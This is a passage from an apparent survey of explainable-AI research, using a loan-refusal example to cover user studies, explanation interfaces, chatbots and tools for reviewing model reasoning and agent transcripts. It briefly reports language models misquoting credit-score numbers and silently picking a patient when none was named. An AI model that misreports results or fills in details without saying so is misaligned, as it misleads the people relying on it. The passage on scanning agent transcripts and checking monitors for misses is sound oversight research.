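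Participants' ratings reflected only part of this advantage. In the pollution example, people who saw the changes marked gave the highest ratings for how clear the relationship between the two sets of weights was, and people rated any explanation of the second task as more helpful than none. In the health example, neither rating differed significantly. Ease-of-use ratings did not differ significantly in either example. Ratings of helpfulness and ease of use alone would have given a designer little reason to prefer the explanation that taught people most.

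Another experiment, with 222 people, used two models that predict the same thing from partly different factors, such as body mass index in one and height and weight in the other. Participants had to read a grid of numbers to convert between the two. The advantage was smaller in this experiment. When people predicted the second model's outputs for health risk, the grid worked no better than a separate explanation.

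The study's design limits what we can conclude from these gains. Participants earned bonuses for accuracy and spent about 70 minutes on the study, so they took more care than most users would. The main measure also compared their predictions with the output of the explanation, a weighted sum that imitates a neural network, rather than with the network's own output. People who do well on this measure have learned the explanation, but how much they know about the network depends on how faithful the explanation is.

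### What a trust rating can establish

In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, October 2025), people played a loan approval game and rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5. Average trust was 2.98 without an explanation, 3.51 with a list of important factors, 3.87 with a more detailed account and 4.22 when people could ask questions.

The study had only 15 participants, and each saw one of four types of explanation, so three or four people saw each type. That is too few to show that the pattern is real, though it may be. The report is also inconsistent about whether each person judged five loans or 15 per system.

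Trust ratings are good evidence of how people feel about a system, so they are useful to a lender that wants to know whether its staff would be willing to use one. But they can't show that the trust is deserved, and a larger sample would not change that. Participants used one AI that was right about 90% of the time and another that was right about 65% of the time, and the published averages combine the two. If explanations raised trust in both, they may have misled people about the worse one.

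One item on the questionnaire reads "I can count on it to be correct all the time". Neither system was always correct, so anyone who agreed was mistaken, yet agreeing raised the trust score. Sunny also notes that people accepted the less accurate AI more readily if they could follow or question its reasoning. This effect could help a lender get people to accept a bad model.

People's stated trust in a model may not match how they use it. In the first apartment experiment, participants given the simple, visible model rated their confidence in its predictions 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than those given the complex, hidden one, but they followed its predictions no more closely. When the researchers repeated the experiment with lower apartment prices, the difference in confidence was no longer significant.

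### Following right and wrong advice

Reliance is a better guide than stated trust because it is behaviour, but more reliance can also be harmful. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people and AI together do better than either alone, using three datasets and an AI about as accurate as the participants. Earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only when the AI alone was better than both the person and the team, so people could gain just by deferring to it.

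With the AI's recommendations, people were more accurate than either they or the AI were alone. Adding explanations did not increase this benefit, but it made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

These effects can cancel out. Suppose the lender's model recommends correctly on 80 of 100 applications, and an officer who overrules a wrong recommendation always decides correctly.

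| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 80) | 74 | 78 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | 8 | 12 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 86 | 86 |

The officer follows the model 90 times instead of 82 but makes as many mistakes as before. The lender might wrongly take the increase as a sign that the explanations are working. If the model were wrong more often, the same change in her behaviour would make her decisions worse.

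Experiments give little reason to expect that people will tell good AI advice from bad. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination lost ground in tasks that involved making decisions but gained in tasks that involved creating content. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

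Such averages may hide conditions in which explanations help. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) argues that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. Across five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how often they agreed with the AI when it was wrong.

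The loan officer faces a similar choice. Suppose the model is wrong on one application in ten, each mistake she lets through adds 20 minutes of work later, and a check always reveals a mistake. Checking an application then saves her two minutes of later work on average, so it is worthwhile for her only if it takes less than two minutes. If she considers only her own time, she is right to ignore a faithful explanation that takes five minutes to check. If the explanation points to one debt on one bank statement, she can check it in seconds. But the applicant bears most of the harm from a wrong refusal, so the officer may check less than the applicant would want.

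This account also fits some of the results on understanding. Participants in the carry-over experiments had a financial reason to study the explanations, and they learned from them. But the account doesn't explain why the house-price participants, who could also win a prize, were no better at predicting the AI. It also doesn't explain why some people misread an explanation after making an effort, as many of the data scientists did.

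### Language models as stand-ins for people

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, which is partly why they are rare. Researchers can run the same tests on language models in large numbers, as Mayne and colleagues did when they had language models predict a model's decisions from its own explanations.

Tests of this kind show whether an explanation contains the information a reader would need, but not whether a person would find and use it. The main results of the apartment experiments came from human limits, such as overlooking a strange layout among too many numbers. A capable language model could easily multiply eight weights by eight values and add the results, so it would probably predict the output of the visible eight-factor model perfectly. The test would then give its highest score to the presentation with which people did worst.

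If people ignore explanations that take too much effort to check, a test that uses a language model as the reader will overestimate how much people learn, because the model processes every word. The model may also already know the subject, or even the dataset, when a loan applicant would not. Comparing the model's predictions with and without the explanation, as Mayne and colleagues did, removes some of that advantage.

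Researchers could instruct a language model to answer as a hurried loan officer would. They would then need to compare its answers with those of real loan officers on the same task. A fair comparison needs unpublished results from people, because the model's training data may include the results of famous experiments.

Agreement between language models and people on one kind of question doesn't show that they will agree on others. The language model that scored descriptions of SAE features for DAFI agreed closely with two researchers, but they were all judging how well the evidence supported a description, and none of them had to use the description to predict anything.

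Language models are more useful for rejecting explanations than for approving them. If a strong model can't predict the lender's decisions any better after reading an explanation, the explanation probably lacks the necessary information, and people are unlikely to do better with it. A lender could discard such explanations and spend its budget for human participants on testing the rest.

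## Designing explanation interfaces for users and decision-makers

A lender has to decide how to present an explanation before testing it on people. It could print the refused applicant's SHAP shares in a letter, draw them as bars, or give her a screen where she can change her own figures and see how the score changes. These options use the same explainer and differ only in the explanation interface.

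In *Human-XAI Interaction*, Chromik and Butz (2021) define an explanation interface as all the outputs of an explanation system that the user can interact with directly. They distinguish interfaces that convey a single explanation from exploratory ones, which let people investigate the model's behaviour themselves.

An exploratory interface needs a lot of software behind it, and Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2026) propose a five-part blueprint for that software in *X-SYS*. Suppose the applicant moves a slider to see what would happen if she paid off £5,000 of debt. The interface passes her request to a coordinating layer, which checks that she is allowed to make it. An explanation service then computes the new explanation, using a model service that runs the lender's model. A data service stores the result with the version of the model that produced it.

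With this separation, the lender can replace SHAP without rebuilding the screen, or give applicants and loan officers different screens that use the same explainer. Unlike a printed letter, the screen also has to respond quickly and keep its explanations traceable. People lose their train of thought if a system takes more than about a second to respond. LIME's three seconds in 2016 would have been too slow, so a lender might compute some explanations in advance. Traceability matters if an applicant appeals after the lender has retrained its model, because the officer needs the explanation from the model that refused her. Labarta and colleagues describe their blueprint as high-level and in need of tailoring. They used it to build one system, for searching and steering the internal parts of models that handle images and text.

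### What researchers had built

Chromik and Butz searched the human-computer interaction literature in December 2020 and reviewed 91 publications, 57 of which presented an interface. Their summary table sorts 68 publications by how people interact with the explanation. Seventeen, the largest group, used explanations to teach people about a subject, such as chess or reading chest X-rays. Another 15 tried to help people work well with an AI that they could not fully understand, and 11 simply conveyed an explanation. Only four let people hold some kind of dialogue with the system.

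Chromik and Butz also derived four design principles from recurring designs and recommendations in the publications they reviewed: add words to pictures, let people ask for more detail, offer several kinds of explanation, and adapt the explanation to the person and situation. None of the publications applied all four in one interface. Because the principles are based on what designers did and advised, following them may or may not help people understand.

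Some individual studies did measure effects. In a multi-day chess study, players improved when an interface highlighted moves and gave written reasons, but highlighting alone did not help. In another study, people felt they understood a system better after reading explanations with no real content, so designers who only ask users whether an explanation helped may keep one that is empty.

### Starting from users' questions

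In question-driven design, designers first find out what people want to know and then choose an explainer that can provide that information. Designers often start instead with an explainer and look for a way to display its output.

The approach grew out of interviews with 20 designers of AI products at IBM, which Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) report in *Questioning the AI*. They showed the designers cards with questions that existing explainers could answer, and asked whether users raised those questions. The questions fell into nine categories. Three were about the model's training data, its output and its performance, and a fourth was about how the model works overall. The other five were about a single case: why this result, why not another, what if an input changed, what would produce a different result, and what could change without affecting the result.

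The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine categories. Another 22 were too specific to one product to be useful elsewhere, and the remaining 24 led the researchers to add five new forms of question to their list. The designers reported their users' questions second-hand and all worked for one company, so the proportions may not hold for other products.

The interviews also showed why the same question can need different answers. One designer worked on a tool that warned of late deliveries. Its users asked why a delivery would be late so they could decide what to do next. They could do nothing about bad weather, but a quick phone call might fix a smaller problem. A list of the most heavily weighted factors would help these users only if they could tell which ones they could influence.

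Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) turned these findings into a method in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*. It has four steps:

1. Ask users what they would want to know about the AI, why they would ask, and what a good answer would look like.
2. Group the questions and decide which ones matter most.
3. Match each group to a type of explanation, with designers and engineers working together.
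4. Build a prototype, check it against what users said they needed, and revise it.

They used the method on a system that predicts which hospital patients are at risk of events such as an unplanned admission. Nine doctors and research nurses produced 54 questions. All nine asked why a patient was at risk, six asked how to reduce the risk, five asked about the training data and four asked about the system's performance. The team answered the questions about why a patient was at risk with a feature attribution. They answered the questions about reducing the risk with a form of counterfactual, which listed the factors whose change would most reduce the predicted risk.

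The first prototype failed the fourth step because its list of factors to change included past emergency visits, which doctors cannot change. One participant had already said that suggestions needed to be practical, and that she could not start "calling everyone born in July". The engineers then stopped the explainer from suggesting unchangeable factors, and the designers linked the remaining factors to actions, such as ordering a vaccine for a patient at risk of pneumonia.

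The revised list could still mislead a doctor, because a change that lowers the model's prediction doesn't necessarily lower the patient's risk. The refused applicant doesn't have this problem, since the model's output is the decision she wants to change. Liao, Pribić and colleagues kept the final system and the last round of user research confidential, so the hospital case shows how to carry out the method but not whether the final system helped doctors make better decisions.

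### Two screens for one refusal

A lender using this method would have to collect questions from real applicants and loan officers. Suppose they asked the questions in the table.

| Question | Type of explanation | Applicant's screen | Loan officer's screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why was she refused? | Feature attribution | Points lost on income, debt and time in the job, compared with the average applicant | The same points, each linked to the document behind it |
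| What would get her an offer? | Counterfactual | Pay off £7,500 of debt, or pay off £6,000 and stay in the job another year | The same options, for when she calls |
| What if a figure were different? | New run of the model | A slider for each figure she can change | A field for entering corrections |
| What data did the lender use? | Record of sources | Each figure, with a button to dispute it | Each figure, with its date and any missing documents |
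| How reliable is the recommendation? | Past performance | How to ask for a human review | How often the model was wrong on similar applications |

The applicant needs to find errors in her file and choose a change she can manage, so her screen should open with her own figures and the changes that would get her an offer. The officer needs to notice when the model lacks relevant information. For example, if the officer learns that the applicant's employer is about to repay her debts, the officer can enter zero for debt, which raises her score to 45, enough for an offer.

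For the fourth step, the lender would give people tasks. It could put a wrong debt in a test file and see how many applicants dispute it, or mix faulty recommendations into an officer's queue and count how many the officer overrules. The designers also have to make several choices that the table doesn't specify, starting with how much to show on the screen at once.

### One explanation or several

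The lender could show the applicant everything in the table at once, or use progressive disclosure, in which people see a short explanation first and ask for more if they want it. Chromik and Butz describe a music recommender with a "Why?" button that opens a simple bar chart and a second button that opens a chart comparing several recommendations. They recommend progressive disclosure because too much detail can overwhelm people. But an applicant might stop at the short explanation and miss a fact she needs, so the short explanation of a refusal should include anything she might have to dispute.

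In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) added three explainers to DashAI, a program for building models without programming, and recruited ten novices and ten experts. Half of the participants generated and studied the explanations one at a time, while the others generated all three and studied them together. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two approaches (p = 0.38).

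With ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. It also compared the groups on satisfaction, so one arrangement may still have taught people more. The paper also claims that explanations improved people's confidence in the system, but the study had no group without explanations for comparison.

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) provides more direct evidence that adding explanations does not by itself correct misunderstandings. The researchers interviewed nine people about an AI that decided whether to raise an applicant's credit card limit. The participants studied three explanations separately and then saw them together on a dashboard. Many picked the one they found most intuitive and used it to answer every question, including those it could not answer. If another explanation seemed to agree, they took that as confirmation,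 and if it didn't, some ignored it. So when a screen shows several explanations, each should at least have a heading that states the question it answers.

### Letting people change the inputs

A slider can show the applicant how the score responds to changes she thinks of herself, which a fixed list of reasons cannot do. In one experiment covered in Chromik and Butz's review, people could freely adjust the details of a university applicant and watch an admissions model's prediction change. They understood the model better than people without this option, but took longer.

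The extra time is probably acceptable for an applicant trying to understand one refusal, but less so for an officer with a queue of files. The applicant also needs limits on the values she can try. If she can set her age to 20 and her time in the job to 15 years, she will see a score for someone who can't exist, and a model trained on real applicants may behave strangely on such inputs.

Lenders may object that sliders reveal the model. If the screen shows the score, someone who knows it is a weighted sum can work out every weight from four slider settings, one as a starting point and one for each of the three factors. The lender could instead show only whether the applicant would get an offer. That would make the formula slower to copy, but it would also make it harder for her to see how close she is to getting an offer.

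An interface that lets users change inputs can lose its benefit if it gives poor feedback. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) had people use a dashboard with sliders for a heart disease model. The users asked for a button to restore the patient's original values, normal ranges beside the inputs, and a clearer sign that a change had altered the prediction. One user gave up on a chart showing how the prediction varied with a factor because it was too inconvenient.

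### Whose judgement comes first

If a loan officer sees an AI's recommendation and explanation before opening the file, she may look only for reasons to agree. Designers can try to prevent this with cognitive forcing, which means adding a step to the interface that makes people think before they accept the AI's suggestion.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such steps in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 people who were choosing how to change meals to cut carbohydrates. One design had people make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only if they asked. Together, these designs significantly reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, compared with ordinary designs that showed a suggestion with an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this over-reliance most. The benefit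 was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so a lender can't assume every officer will benefit equally.

Deciding first may also lead an officer to defend her own answer against good advice. In the earlier example of 100 applications, an officer with explanations followed 78 of the 80 right recommendations and 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so she made 86 correct decisions. If deciding first reduced these numbers to 74 and 6, she would make 88 correct decisions. If it reduced them to 70 and 6, she would make only 84, even though she followed just as few wrong recommendations. The lender therefore has to measure, on its own staff, how much deciding first reduces the following of both right and wrong recommendations.

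Forced steps also take time. A 30-second wait on each of 100,000 applications adds up to about 830 hours. The lender could require the step only for cases where the model is often wrong, or where a document conflicts with the figures the model used. The red warning in the apartment-price experiments also appeared only in some cases. But if officers learn that the step marks the doubtful cases, they may stop checking the others.

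### Explanations in conversation

Dashboards and sliders require people to know where on the screen to find the answer to their question. In a conversational interface, the applicant can type "Would it help if I paid off my car loan?" and the system chooses the explanation. She can also ask follow-up questions, which fits the finding from the design interviews that people's questions become more specific as they learn about a system.

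A language model can run the conversation without generating the explanation itself. In the assistant that Barbu and colleagues tested, it only picks from 20 functions, such as computing SHAP values for a patient or finding a counterfactual. Ordinary software then runs the function and displays the result in a fixed template. The language model never sees the result, so it can't reverse a sign or misquote a number, as language models have done when narrating credit scores. This also keeps patients' records away from the company that supplies the language model.

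The system can still run the wrong function. On a benchmark of 343 requests, the language model used in the study, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, chose the right function and details, or correctly chose no function, 87% of the time. It was right on 94% of simple requests but on only two of the 15 that conflicted with something earlier in the conversation. Some of the other language models chose patient 0 or 1 without telling the user when the request didn't specify a patient. In the lender's version, a similar error could give an applicant a correctly computed explanation of someone else's refusal. The benchmark deliberately included many difficult requests, so errors may be rarer in ordinary use, but each answer should still show whose file it describes.

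Conversation may also make people too willing to follow the AI. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a conversational interface with a dashboard. People who used the conversational interface understood the AI better and trusted it more, but both groups relied on it too much. A version that used a language model to make the conversation richer increased this over-reliance. The researchers suspect that both interfaces made people think they understood the AI more deeply than they did. If they are right, a lender that adds a chatbot and finds that its officers understand the model better still has to check whether they overrule it when they should.

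Barbu and colleagues made a similar comparison with people who worked or studied in healthcare. Each participant used both a chat assistant and a dashboard to answer questions about the heart disease model, and both interfaces used the same explainers. The researchers recruited ten people but excluded five whose answers showed signs of AI assistance or other dishonest participation, so the results come from only five.

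Those five rated the chat higher for ease of use, clarity and how well they felt they understood the system, with a median difference of two points on a five-point scale. Ratings of trust and likely future use showed no difference at the median. The researchers interviewed three of the five, and all three wanted a tool that combined the two interfaces. Five people are too few to establish which interface is better, but their mistakes are useful to a designer.

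Participants made one mistake only with the dashboard. When asked which factor contributed most to a particular patient's prediction, all five named the factor that mattered most across all patients. The dashboard showed both rankings, and two participants said they weren't sure which to use. With the chat, four of the five named the right factor, because the assistant returned only that patient's ranking.

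Another mistake was specific to the chat. When asked to describe the model behind the predictions, one participant named the language model that ran the conversation, but the predictions came from a small decision tree. A loan officer who made this mistake might judge the lender's model by how well the chatbot writes. The interface could reduce this risk by showing the model's name, accuracy and output in a separate panel beside the chat.

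### Questions that an explanation can't answer

Chat and dashboards both give people access to more explanations, but people can misread the ones they already have. Xuan and colleagues found that their nine interviewees mostly understood what an explanation showed. But when the interviewees wanted to know something it didn't show, they rarely noticed that the information was missing. Instead, they inferred an answer from their own assumptions about how the explanation worked.

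Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky, because people can interpret them correctly only if they know details that the explanation hides. The interviewees saw SHAP shares, a counterfactual, and a set of curves called individual conditional expectation (ICE), each of which shows how the prediction for one person changes as one factor varies. They made mistakes with all three, and the refused applicant could make the same ones with the points formula:

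- **SHAP shares.** One interviewee reasoned that since some factors had contributed negatively, their values must be too low. Debt contributed −8 to the applicant's score, so by this logic she should borrow more.
- **Counterfactual.** Seven of the nine assumed that the factors in the smallest set of changes were the most important ones. An applicant who learned that she could get a loan by paying off £7,500 would conclude that debt had hurt her most, when income had.
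- **ICE curves.** All nine judged importance from features such as the steepness of a curve. The steepest of the applicant's three lines is the one for time in the job, at three points a year, but that factor cost her the fewest points.

A conventional chatbot did not reliably correct these mistakes. It answered each question with a suitable explanation but did not mention that the person had misread the earlier one. After reading the feature attribution, one interviewee still insisted on using the ICE curves to find the most important factor.

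Explanation Navigator, the chatbot that Xuan and colleagues built in response, adds a check on whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. For every explainer, it has an entry on what the explanation is for, how the explainer produces it, and what people can't conclude from it. A language model compares the user's question with the entry for the explanation on the screen. If that explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot explains why and then displays one that can. If an applicant looking at the ICE curves asked which factor mattered most, the chatbot would explain that each curve shows the effect of changing one figure, not how much that figure contributed to her present score. It would then display her SHAP shares.

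Xuan and colleagues tested this online with 316 people, most of whom had little knowledge of AI. Each person saw either SHAP shares or ICE curves for two applicants. A third had only the explanation and a short note on what it showed. Another third also had a chatbot that described the explanation's limits but offered no second explanation, and the rest had the full Navigator. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. For six of these questions, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation" because the explanation did not contain the answer.

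| Questions answered correctly | Explanation only | Limits explained | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, no answer in the explanation | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE, no answer in the explanation | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| SHAP, answer in the explanation | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

People without a chatbot failed to recognise most of the unanswerable questions. Explaining the limits helped, and adding a second explanation helped more. The groups with chatbots did not simply learn to answer "cannot tell" every time, because that would have lowered their accuracy on the answerable questions, and it went up. (The paper's overall accuracy figures for SHAP don't quite match these. For people with only the explanation, the rows above average to 44%, while the paper reports 49%.)

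Some of the gain over the group without a chatbot may come from practice. The people with chatbots had to ask at least ten questions and spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 minutes for the others. Practice can't explain the advantage of the full Navigator over the chatbot that only explained limits, since those two groups spent almost the same time. No online group had a chatbot that offered a second explanation without mentioning limits, so the evidence that such a chatbot isn't enough comes from the nine interviews.

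The experiment also tested whether people knew what an explanation could show, but did not measure whether they could then get a loan or overrule a bad recommendation. Even with the full Navigator, people answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions wrongly, for example by drawing unsupported conclusions. A lender should therefore not rely on a chatbot to prevent misreadings that the lender can foresee. If applicants are likely to ask what to change, the letter should include a counterfactual from the start.

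### What people like and what makes them check

In the SHAP groups, people who had learned only about the explanation's limits rated it as less detailed than people who had seen no chatbot, although they understood it better. The full Navigator avoided this drawback, probably because it gave people something in place of the answer they couldn't get. Participants in the meal experiment also disliked the designs that did most to stop them from following wrong advice. One study in Chromik and Butz's review found that people don't necessarily perform best with the interfaces they prefer.

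If a lender chooses between screens by asking staff which they prefer, it may therefore pick the one that leads to the least checking. Commercial pressures also discourage checking. In the interviews by Liao, Gruen and Miller, a designer of a medical product said that any added explanation interrupted doctors' workflow, their main concern. Other interviewees worried that showing a model's reasoning would expose flaws and put users off. But a loan officer who stops trusting a flawed model is using the explanation well, even if the lender sees that as a drawback.

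Preferences still matter, because people work around interfaces that annoy them. An officer who has to record her own decision before seeing the model's can type "refuse" every time and change it afterwards. The lender could detect this by checking its records for whether first decisions vary with the applications and how long officers take to make them. It could also make checking easier, for instance by opening the bank statement at the debt in question, so that officers have less reason to avoid it.

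The conflict is weaker for the applicant. She already has a strong reason to examine a refusal, and an extra step on her screen is more likely to make her give up than think harder. A lender might prefer to include that step, since fewer applicants would dispute their refusals. The officer's screen should therefore make it harder to accept a recommendation without looking at the file, while the applicant's should make it as easy as possible to correct a figure or ask for a review.

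## Interfaces for checking reasoning, internal features and explanations in bulk

The applicant and the loan officer each look at one decision at a time. A reviewer at the lender, or an outside auditor, may have 100,000 refusals to check, each with its own reasoning text. The reviewer has to choose which ones to open, judge whether the reasoning in each is sound, and record a verdict that someone else can check. That verdict has to be more specific than "bad reasoning". If the reviewer writes that the model counted the car loan twice in step four, a colleague can open that step and add up the debts herself.

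An interface may help with only part of this work. A clear diagram makes one chain of reasoning easier to judge, but the reviewer still has to decide which of the 100,000 chains to open.

### Finding the wrong step

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a different layout helps people find mistakes in a language model's reasoning. The study used worked solutions to school maths problems. Each solution had four to seven steps, and most contained a planted error, such as a miscount, a wrong unit conversion or an invented fact.

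Each participant saw ten solutions in one of four formats. The baseline was a plain chain of thought. The interactive chain of thought (iCoT) showed the same reasoning one step at a time, with colours linking each number to the problem. The interactive program of thought (iPoT) turned the steps into lines of simple code, and the interactive graph (iGraph) drew them as boxes joined by arrows. Participants judged whether each solution was correct and, if it wasn't, typed the number of the wrong step. The researchers recruited 129 undergraduates and excluded four who had answered implausibly fast or slowly.

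| Format | Correct verdicts | Wrong step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| iCoT | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| iPoT | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| iGraph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy, although iCoT's advantage was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047 and 0.045). The interactive formats did not differ significantly from one another in verdict accuracy, so the graph may not be the best of the three. No two formats differed significantly in time. The paper prints an identical test statistic for verdicts, wrong steps and time, which is probably a copying error, so the comparisons between pairs of formats are more reliable evidence.

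The verdicts are hard to interpret because nine of each person's ten solutions were wrong. Someone who marked every solution incorrect would have scored 90%, more than any group averaged. The wrong step is much harder to guess, since a random choice among four to seven steps is right at most a quarter of the time. The rise from 66% to 85% in identifying the wrong step is therefore better evidence that the graph helped.

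Each person in the study saw only one sound solution, which is too few to measure how often each format leads people to reject good reasoning. That rate matters to the lender because, if most of its reasoning texts are sound, false alarms could outnumber real errors, as they would if the lender used METR's detector on its decisions.

Participants' ratings only partly matched their performance. They rated the graph highest for understanding, finding errors and overall satisfaction, and iPoT the most engaging. But iCoT was the format people most wanted to use for studying maths in future, even though its users were the least accurate of the three interactive groups and gave it low ratings for understanding and finding errors.

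The experiment can't separate the effects of the individual design features. All the interactive formats had coloured numbers and a summary of the problem, which the plain text lacked, so these may account for much of the gain.

In the experiment, a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, converted the solutions into each format from data in which the wrong step was already marked. A lender wouldn't know where the errors were, so a model that redraws a chain of thought as a graph might correct a mistake or add one without anyone noticing. The reviewer would then be checking a graph that doesn't match the original reasoning. Even a chain of thought without errors may not be the reasoning that produced the decision.

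### Choosing which explanations to open

Zhou and colleagues chose the solutions for their participants, but a reviewer with thousands of explanations has to choose which ones to check. For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners about this problem. One said that in practice people usually look at a sample, which is "not very satisfactory".

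The researchers then built ExCritique, a tool for reviewing the explanations that a model writes for its answers to multiple-choice questions about images. Software gives each explanation three scores between 0 and 1:

- Visual Fidelity is the share of the explanation's claims about the image that another model confirms by looking at the image.
- Contrastiveness measures how strongly the explanation supports the model's answer compared with the alternatives.
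- Concept Attribution is the share of the relevant things in the image that the explanation mentions.

Charts show how the scores are distributed across the dataset. The reviewer can select a range on each chart, for example to find explanations with high Contrastiveness but low Visual Fidelity, and a map then displays the matching items. When she opens one, she sees the image, the question, the explanation and the working behind each score.

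Sixteen people with experience in machine learning, most of them PhD students, tried both ExCritique and a spreadsheet-style interface. They had ten minutes with each to find as many faulty explanations or questionable scores as they could. The spreadsheet had the same information and let them sort items by score, but had no linked charts or interactive filters.

Participants flagged an average of 2.44 items with ExCritique and 1.69 with the spreadsheet (p = 0.04). The number of items they opened did not differ significantly (6.25 and 5.56). They therefore flagged about 39% of the items they opened with ExCritique and 30% with the spreadsheet, which is consistent with the filters leading them to more suspicious items.

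However, Hossain and colleagues counted an item whenever a participant raised a concern about it, without checking whether the concern was justified. A tool that only made people more suspicious would also have increased the count. If the researchers had planted faults, as Zhou and colleagues did, they could have measured how many of those faults participants found and how many of their concerns were unfounded.

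Participants said ExCritique helped them understand the explanations' quality and the automated scores better. They did not rate it significantly higher for efficiency, and its average usability score was slightly lower than the spreadsheet's (69.7 versus 72.5 out of 100). Some found the map cluttered. Hossain and colleagues expect its advantage to grow with practice, but ten minutes per interface was too short to test that.

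Even with better filters, reviewers still need to choose carefully which explanations to open. At about six explanations every ten minutes, one person working full time would need well over a year to open 100,000.

### When the score that directs attention is wrong

A reviewer who uses automated scores to decide which explanations to open will inherit any errors in those scores. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, a model was asked how a cow and a sheep in a picture were related. It answered symbiosis, but the correct answer was competition. Its explanation mentioned both animals, so the explanation got a perfect Concept Attribution score of 1.0 despite supporting the wrong answer.

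Contrastiveness worked better in that case. The scoring model gave a probability of 0.915 that the explanation supported symbiosis and 0.995 that it supported competition. The Contrastiveness score is the first probability divided by the sum of the probabilities for all the options. The other options added almost nothing, so the score was 0.479. A reviewer could have found this explanation by looking for low Contrastiveness scores.

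She would have missed another one, about which of two solutions had a higher concentration of particles. The model wrongly answered that the concentrations were equal, but its explanation scored 1.0 for Contrastiveness and 0.75 for Visual Fidelity. In the researchers' demonstration, the user finds it by first filtering for wrong answers. The lender can't filter its refusals this way because it seldom learns whether someone it refused would have repaid.

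Scores can also be too low. Before calculating Contrastiveness, the software hides the answer options in the explanation, so that the explanation can't score well just by repeating the answer. In one example, where the question was about the colour of a shirt, this left almost nothing to score. That explanation was bad anyway, but a good explanation that depended on colour could get a low score for the same reason.

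A bad explanation with a high score is a worse problem than a good one with a low score, because the reviewer may never open the bad one, while checking the good one takes only a few minutes. Suppose 500 of 10,000 explanations are faulty, and 300 of those are among the 1,000 with the lowest scores. If the reviewer checks only low-scoring explanations, she will find many faults but learn nothing about the 200 among the other 9,000. If she also checks 100 random explanations from the 9,000, she has about an 89% chance of finding at least one of those 200, and can start to estimate how many faults the score misses. Zhang and colleagues' audit rule reserves some checks for randomly chosen factors for a similar reason.

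The score may also influence the reviewer's verdict once she has opened an item. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research in which displaying quality scores affected how people judged a model's answers. An interface could use the score to select items but hide it until the reviewer has recorded her verdict. Her verdict would then also be an independent check on the score.

### Searching the transcripts of AI agents

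Reviewers face the same problem with AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to work through a task over many turns. Transluce notes that the transcript of a single run can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. Its tool Docent is designed to help people find problems in large collections of these transcripts, such as unexpected behaviour by the agent or a task that was impossible because required software was missing.

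The reviewer starts with a question, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist and, if so, which files and why (an example from Transluce's documentation). A language model answers the question for each transcript separately, and another step groups the answers by cause. If the lender used an agent to process loan applications, a reviewer could ask whether it had refused anyone for lack of a document that was already in the file. She could then open a few transcripts from each group.

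Transluce's *Search and Clustering* no longer recommends the original search screen as the main way to work with Docent. Users now have their own coding agent write an analysis plan, which Docent displays as a series of steps with their inputs, prompts and outputs, so a colleague can see how the reviewer reached a result. Reviewers can also record verdicts by attaching structured labels to individual runs.

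But the groups and counts depend on how well the language model read the transcripts. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, advises anyone who builds an automated transcript scanner to check a subset of its results against known correct answers. One person may be enough to check the results for an objective question, such as whether the agent wrote valid code. The subset should include transcripts in which the scanner found nothing, because a reviewer who checks only the hits can measure false alarms but not misses.

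### Reading features and attribution graphs

A developer can start checking a model's internals with a single SAE feature. Neuronpedia has a page for each feature, described in *SAE Features*, which shows the feature's label, the texts that activate it most strongly, and the tokens it makes more or less likely. The developer can also enter text to see whether the feature activates. To check the label "overdue payments", for example, she could try "She has never missed a payment". If the feature activates on that sentence too, it may respond to any mention of payment history.

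A Neuronpedia user can record what she finds about a feature in a comment or add the feature to a list, but many features may never get this attention. One feature is labeled "phrases related to website features and user engagement", a label GPT-4o-mini wrote after a bot requested it. The tokens it promotes include "Href" and "onLoad", terms from web page code, but also fragments such as "ureau" that have no obvious connection to websites. The feature was active on about 190 of the 3.1 million sampled tokens (0.006%). Its page has no comments and it is in no lists, so a visitor can't tell whether anyone has checked the label.

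Neuronpedia also lets people search more than 50 million features and similar directions in models' internal activity. If the developer searches by label, she will miss features with wrong labels, and even a label with a high description score can be wrong. She can avoid this by running a text through the model and looking for the features that respond most. Running a refused applicant's file would give her a list of active features, but it wouldn't show which of them affected the decision.

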